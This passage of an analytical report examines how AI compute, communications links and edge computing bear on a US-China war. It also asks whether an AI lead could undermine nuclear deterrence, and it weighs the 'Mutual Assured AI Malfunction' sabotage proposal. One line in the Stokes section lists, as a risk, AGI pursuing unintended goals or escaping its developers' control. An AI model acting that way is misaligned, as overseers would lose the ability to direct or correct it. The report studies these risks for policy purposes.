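| Protected data centres nearer the war | Combining sensor reports across a region, planning supplies | They keep working for anyone they can still reach, usually by cable |
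| Servers with brigades and battalions | Coordinating hundreds of drones, passing targets to weapons | They keep directing nearby units |
| Chips inside drones and vehicles | Recognising targets, avoiding obstacles, keeping formation | Each machine carries on alone |

Kaluderovic thinks that in most modern battles, connections will be degraded but not lost, which makes servers near the front especially valuable. A server that can manage a battalion's drones might cost $5 million, including protection, cooling and backup power, or $10,000 per drone if it coordinates 500. That is a lot compared with the price of a cheap attack drone, but it could be worthwhile if the server kept most of the 500 from flying to places the enemy had already left.

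American companies have begun to sell this kind of equipment. *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Amazon has chosen the weapons company Anduril as its preferred national security provider for a data centre that can move with troops.

### What a satellite link can carry

A high-definition video feed from one drone takes about 10 megabits per second. A terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine relies on, can send between 10 and 30 megabits per second, enough for one to three video feeds and little else.

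To send video from 1,000 drones, a force would need 10,000 megabits per second, or between 333 and 1,000 terminals. Since a commander wouldn't want to watch 1,000 videos, each drone could instead use its own chips to analyse its video and send only a short description of what it found. Kaluderovic estimates that all 1,000 drones would then need about 100 megabits per second, 99% less, which four to ten terminals could carry.

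Other military uses need far less. A 1,000-word plan is about 48,000 bits of text, which even the slowest terminal in this range could send in about five thousandths of a second. The same terminal would need 13 minutes to send a one-gigabyte satellite image and most of a day to send 100 gigabytes of sensor recordings. Over a very poor connection, a headquarters could therefore exchange text with a distant language model, but it couldn't use a distant data centre to search raw video from the battlefield.

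Starlink's satellites are hard to jam because there are thousands of them, but an enemy near the front can jam the terminals on the ground. The service can also fail without an attack, as it did in July 2025, when a worldwide outage disrupted Ukrainian military communications. Kaluderovic thinks Ukraine has no other link that could support its present pace of operations, and its way of fighting would collapse within days without Starlink. The July outage was too short to test this forecast.

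### Distance, jamming and cables in the western Pacific

China's data centres are much closer to Taiwan than America's are. Horinger is about 1,900 km from the Chinese coast opposite the island, and northern Virginia is about 12,600 km from Taiwan. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through a cable, so a round trip would take at least 19 milliseconds to Horinger and 126 to Virginia. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would move about one metre during the shorter delay and six metres during the longer one. An error of six metres would be too large for a program steering the drone into a moving target, but an officer waiting for a plan wouldn't notice either delay.

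China's bigger advantage is that its data can reach the coast through cables on its own territory, which nobody can jam. American missiles could cut some of these cables or destroy the buildings where they meet, but data could take other routes through a dense network. Chinese ships, aircraft and drones would still need radio or satellite links beyond the coast, and American forces could jam those links over the strait. The links would often be only a few hundred kilometres long, so the PLA would have more ways to replace a jammed one, such as using aircraft to relay signals.

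American data would have to cross the Pacific, mostly through undersea cables to Japan, Guam and other islands. Cables are thin, their routes are public, and a ship can break one by dragging its anchor. According to Taiwanese officials, two Chinese vessels cut both cables to Matsu, a group of small islands that Taiwan governs, in February 2023. The islanders had very slow internet for about 50 days, even though it was peacetime and a repair ship could work safely.

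Satellites can't fully replace a lost cable. A modern undersea cable can carry more than 100 million megabits per second, enough for ten million drone videos, while a Starlink terminal can send three drone videos at best. But several cables run to Japan and Guam, so China would have to cut most of them at about the same time, and military headquarters would give their own traffic priority on whatever was left. Taiwan is in a worse position because the PLA could surround the island, and ships at sea have no cable at all.

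The United States could put more computing closer to the fight. A data centre in Tokyo would be about 2,100 km from Taiwan, so its delay would be about the same as Horinger's. But it would be within range of Chinese missiles, like the American bases in Japan, and the United States would need the Japanese government's consent to use it. Hawaii is much safer, but it is about 8,000 km from Taiwan and still depends on cables. American planners therefore have to trade proximity against safety, while China can run cables to its own sites in both its coastal provinces and its interior.

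### What edge computing can and can't replace

A force that loses contact with distant data centres can still use AI models that run on board its vehicles and drones. The space and electricity available on board limit how large those models can be. An Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts, more than many small drones use to fly, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs two H100s at its usual precision. A small drone has to use a model that performs only one or two tasks, such as recognising a vehicle and steering towards it.

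A warship has much more room and power. Its generators produce several megawatts, and a rack of 72 leading Nvidia chips draws a little over 100 kilowatts. Even if those chips had no more memory than H100s, one rack could run 36 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model. A destroyer cut off from outside networks could still use AI to help with translation, maintenance, planning and analysing its own sensor data, if the navy had installed the rack and protected it from salt, shock and heat.

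However, the ship's models wouldn't have data from other ships and satellites. If a Chinese convoy changed course beyond the range of the ship's own radar, more chips on board wouldn't help the ship find it. The drones in Kaluderovic's imagined battle near Kharkiv have the same problem, because Ukrainian sensors detect the guns moving but can't send that information to the drones. Edge computing lets each machine keep working after its link fails, but it can't replace the information that the link carried.

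Small computers at the front can't do much training either. When an enemy changes its jamming or decoys, engineers may need recordings from many units and a large data centre to adapt their models, but the units don't need a constant connection. At an assumed 100 megabits per second, a ship could download a new 140-gigabyte model in about three hours, perhaps during a break in the jamming. Sending sensor recordings home would take longer, and in port it may be quicker to fly them home on a disk. A country with more compute could still send its forces better updates as long as they could reconnect every few days.

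Between updates, forces have only the chips they brought with them, and either country could supply enough of those. Putting a 72-chip rack on each of 100 warships would take 7,200 chips. Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, together they would equal about 1% of China's estimated stock. The United States' several-fold lead in computing power at home would matter less the more often jamming and cut cables isolated the two forces.

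## Whether a large lead could overturn deterrence

In theory, a large enough lead in AI could let one country defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Its AI would have to find, disable or intercept nearly every weapon the rival could fire back, before the rival learned to hide them better. The current American lead in AI models, six to nine months, is probably too short for that. But even if a lead never produced such AI, a rival that expected it to might attack first.

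Nobody has built AI this capable. There is good evidence about how submarines hide and how fast missiles fly, but experts can only reason about what future AI could do about either, and they disagree.

### Two conditions for a decisive advantage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who favour a race assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would happen only if the AI brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and also undermined existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation.

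If military capability improved gradually, rivals could keep up by building similar systems, or interfere before the leader had finished. Katzke and Futerman are less sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks, would give its first developer such an advantage. The benefits of AGI might come from spreading it through the economy, which another country might do better. Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions only for the sake of argument, so their paper isn't evidence that either condition will hold.

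### Whether one side could leap ahead

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the first condition. It argues that AI development has no endpoint and that competitors will copy each advance. It notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It also puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, but the November estimates of six to nine months are more recent. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also considers it unlikely that either side will gain a lead large enough for hegemony.

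These arguments are based on how AI has developed so far. They would be unreliable if AI began to improve itself much faster than people could improve it, which is how most people who expect a leap think it would happen.

Even then, manufacturing would delay some of the results. Suppose American AI designs a much better interceptor missile, and Chinese AI can produce an equally good design nine months later. If the missile takes two years to build, China will have its design 15 months before the first American missile is delivered. But a program that searches satellite images or breaks into networks doesn't have to be manufactured, and nine months might be long enough to use it. A sudden leap is therefore most plausible in finding weapons and attacking command systems, both of which are ways to defeat nuclear retaliation.

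### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that an attacker could defeat that capability by destroying all the weapons at once, stopping the order to fire them, or shooting down the missiles.

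Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine sonar recordings with readings from magnetic sensors, which detect steel hulls, and from satellite radar, which might detect faint wakes. But the searching country would have to place a huge number of sensors in the sea, some in waters where the enemy could destroy them. The enemy could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets.

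China's submarines may be easier to follow than America's. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. Chinese submarines also have to pass between islands to reach the open Pacific, but they can stay near home, where China can protect them.

China and Russia carry some of their nuclear missiles on trucks. AI could help the United States find the trucks, because American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than analysts can review. But the trucks can hide in tunnels or under netting, move at night or under cloud, and drive among decoys.

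The trucks can also drive faster. If a missile arrives half an hour after the last sighting, a truck travelling at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. At 90 km/h, the area is about 6,400 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures, but the area grows with the square of the speed, so a faster truck can offset some of the benefit of better AI. The attacker could keep tracking the truck, but would then need a missile that could change course in flight.

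An attacker also has to find nearly everything. If a country has 100 launchers and an attack has the same independent chance of destroying each one, the results would be:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

In practice the misses wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fools the software once will probably fool it many times. That would raise the attacker's chance of destroying every launcher, but a failed attack could leave dozens intact. Leaders couldn't know beforehand which outcome they would get, since nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets.

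### Command systems and missile defences

An attacker could try to cut the links between a country's leaders and its weapons, but the American nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground and might survive a direct nuclear hit, so locating them more precisely wouldn't help an attacker much. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to help, perhaps by delaying a response while the attacker hunts for submarines and missile trucks.

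Lalwani and Winter-Levy made this assessment before the newest AI models broke into AISI's best-defended test network and before Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used encryption. These events make it more plausible that one country could have a cyber capability its rival didn't know about, but neither is evidence that anyone can break into a nuclear command system, which may use separate networks and old equipment. An attacker would also have to practise on a model of a secret system without knowing how accurate the model was.

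Cutting the links might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders.

Missile defence requires data on the enemy's decoys and many interceptors, as well as good predictions. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, at about 20 times the speed of sound, and it can release decoys alongside its warheads. AI could help tell the warheads from the decoys, but only if it had reliable data on the decoys, which an enemy would try to hide or falsify. If 200 warheads each came with nine convincing decoys, a defence would face 2,000 objects and need 4,000 interceptors to fire two at each.

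Building that many would take years, and the other side would notice. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. A country facing a perfect defence could still try underwater drones or smuggled bombs.

### How many surviving weapons are too many

The attacker might not need to be perfect at any one stage. Suppose a country has 300 missiles with one warhead each. If an attack destroys 90% of them and missile defences stop 90% of the rest, three get through. If both figures are 70%, 27 get through.

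Winter-Levy describes two views of an AI lead that could reduce nuclear retaliation but not prevent it entirely. Most academic specialists think even a few nuclear explosions in cities would be unacceptable, so reducing the number wouldn't free a government to attack. US policy has long been to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If limiting damage matters, AI could change the nuclear balance well before it could find every weapon. An enemy that believed American losses would be small would also take American threats more seriously.

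*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could threaten mutual deterrence. A nuclear first strike that destroyed the enemy's ability to retaliate could start and end a great-power war within hours. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably survive, but they agree that very fast progress could change their answer. They compare how fast AI creates new military advantages with how fast the threatened country adapts. If the advantages appear faster than the country can adapt, it is exposed until it catches up.

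The danger would be greatest if China didn't notice the advance. Millions of new sensors in the ocean would alert China, but a better program for analysing pictures the United States already had might not, so China could lose much of its ability to hide its weapons without knowing it. This advantage would help the United States in a surprise attack, but it wouldn't make American threats more frightening unless Chinese leaders knew about it, and revealing it would prompt them to move their weapons.

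An American president would also have to trust the software enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but have had little success forcing it to change policies it cares about.

Winter-Levy argues that as long as retaliation remains possible, contests between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side will risk more. In a war over Taiwan, this could favour Beijing because it regards the island as its own territory. The United States might accept a compromise even while winning at sea, because it feared how China would respond to defeat.

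A lead could also make a nuclear accident more likely without breaking deterrence. A government worried that its nuclear weapons could be destroyed might build more of them or give junior officers the authority to launch them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* stresses that countries' beliefs about technological progress can affect the risks they take in adding AI to their nuclear forces. A government might therefore take such risks in response to a rival's lead even if the lead had given the rival no new ability to destroy weapons.

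### Whether AGI would bring dominance

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, reaches a cautious conclusion in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security in Washington. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is about to, without predicting when, and describes five ways it could affect the balance of power:

- It could increase economic growth and productive capacity.
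- It could give one country more influence over the information people around the world receive.
- It could bring new military capabilities.
- It could pursue goals its developers didn't intend, or escape their control.
- It could have further political effects.

The fourth could weaken the country that built AGI first. A government that rushed to deploy AGI in its armed forces might damage its own defences.

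Stokes concludes that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. A country would have to use AGI for particular jobs, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. Suppose a missile costs $1 billion to design, and 1,000 of them cost another $3 billion to build. If AGI designed the missile for free, the government would save a quarter of the total, which is useful but not enough to overwhelm a rival.

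Stokes calls the method "informed speculation", and no one can yet test its conclusion directly. The conclusion is consistent with evidence about today's AI, including from the war with Iran, in which American forces could process targets much faster than they could hit them. It is also about human-level AI, while Katzke and Futerman write about much more capable AI, so both could be right.

Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. In the second phase, the country that is behind has a reason to act before its rival gets AGI.

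### Why a lead could provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would let the United States destroy China's deterrent, China has good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. China might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. They think a race could avoid a serious risk of war only if rivals were unaware of what superintelligence means, the project stayed secret, or rivals believed they might still win the race.

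The last exception becomes weaker as the lead grows, because a country that is three years behind has less hope of catching up than one that is three months behind, and may see an attack as its only chance. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a larger American lead would be more valuable but also more likely to provoke an attack.

They describe the contest as a *trust dilemma*, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, racing together is worth 1, and showing restraint while the other races is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country shows restraint, then restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above one half. If racing alone were worth 4, racing would be better whatever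 the other country did, and the contest would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections could raise *p*. Katzke and Futerman think inspections would work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public and could use the same data centres for both.

### The proposal to deter through sabotage

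Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that rivals would sabotage any AI project that came close to dominance. They compared this with nuclear deterrence and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They reasoned that a country would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI, and would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control. Rivals could therefore threaten to secretly degrade the model's training and, if that failed, to physically damage the computers.

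*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims in this argument. One is a prediction that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The other is a recommendation that the United States and China improve their AI slowly together, with each able to stop the other. Even if the prediction is true, the recommendation could be unwise, because two countries that keep preparing to attack data centres could easily end up at war.

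There is some evidence that sabotage can delay a strategic programme. The Stuxnet malware, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. No government is known to have sabotaged the training of a leading AI model, so the rest of the case for MAIM relies on reasoning about how governments would behave.

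One objection is that governments can't easily see how close a project is to success. Satellites can measure a data centre's size and heat, but they can't show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Stokes warns that AGI might not arrive at a clear, observable moment. Suppose one project in 20 is dangerous, and spies see warning signs in 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. If a government attacked every project with warning signs, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

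Another objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. A nuclear test is a single event that instruments can detect, but AI models improve every few months, and each improvement may seem too small to justify a war. American developers could cross a line that Chinese leaders had never announced, or Chinese leaders could keep moving the line to avoid a war.

Developers can also spread their computing across many sites and keep copies of their models, so an attack on one site would probably only delay a project, and the attacker would have to strike again. This favours the United States, which has several times as many chips and could lose more of them. MAIM may therefore restrain China more than the United States. A spy inside a company could do more lasting damage by corrupting or stealing the model, however many data centres the company had.

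MAIM depends on fear of a rival's superintelligence, which China may not share. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but still matters less to China's AI developers than to Silicon Valley. If Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence, it is less likely to attack an American project, but its threats will also do less to stop one.

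### A plan to stop China, and Chinese replies

Stokes recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He mentions that China could make a surprise breakthrough. The United States would then fall behind despite having more compute.

The measures range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has AGI (The Star, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first*, 2026). Officials would have to choose targets and weapons while considering the risk of a general war. Stokes said at an event in early September that agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages in which Stokes suggests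 that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

Officials can hold an exercise without having decided to attack, and it might persuade them that an attack would fail. But China can't be sure of its purpose. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres because of how China might use them later "the height of recklessness", The Star reported. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, warned in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that talk of bombing data centres was already spreading among governments.

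American officials considered this kind of attack on China in 1963 and 1964, when they discussed striking its nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, even though they had a much clearer target than an AI project would offer and China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

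Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, replied to Stokes on 5 September. According to Taiwan's yam News (2026), he wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war, and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against the American mainland. Hu also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal, and said the threats were meant to prevent a war. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) accused Stokes of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think-tank report isn't American policy, but said discussing such strikes openly would poison relations.

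These are the views of a commentator and a news site, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. Other Chinese specialists emphasise cooperation. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS at Tsinghua University, welcomed Trump and Xi's May agreement to begin government talks on AI, and called on the two countries to work together on governing it. Stokes also wants a diplomatic channel with China that covers AGI. Each government could use it to tell the other which projects it considered threatening, though it might be reluctant to reveal how it had found out about them.
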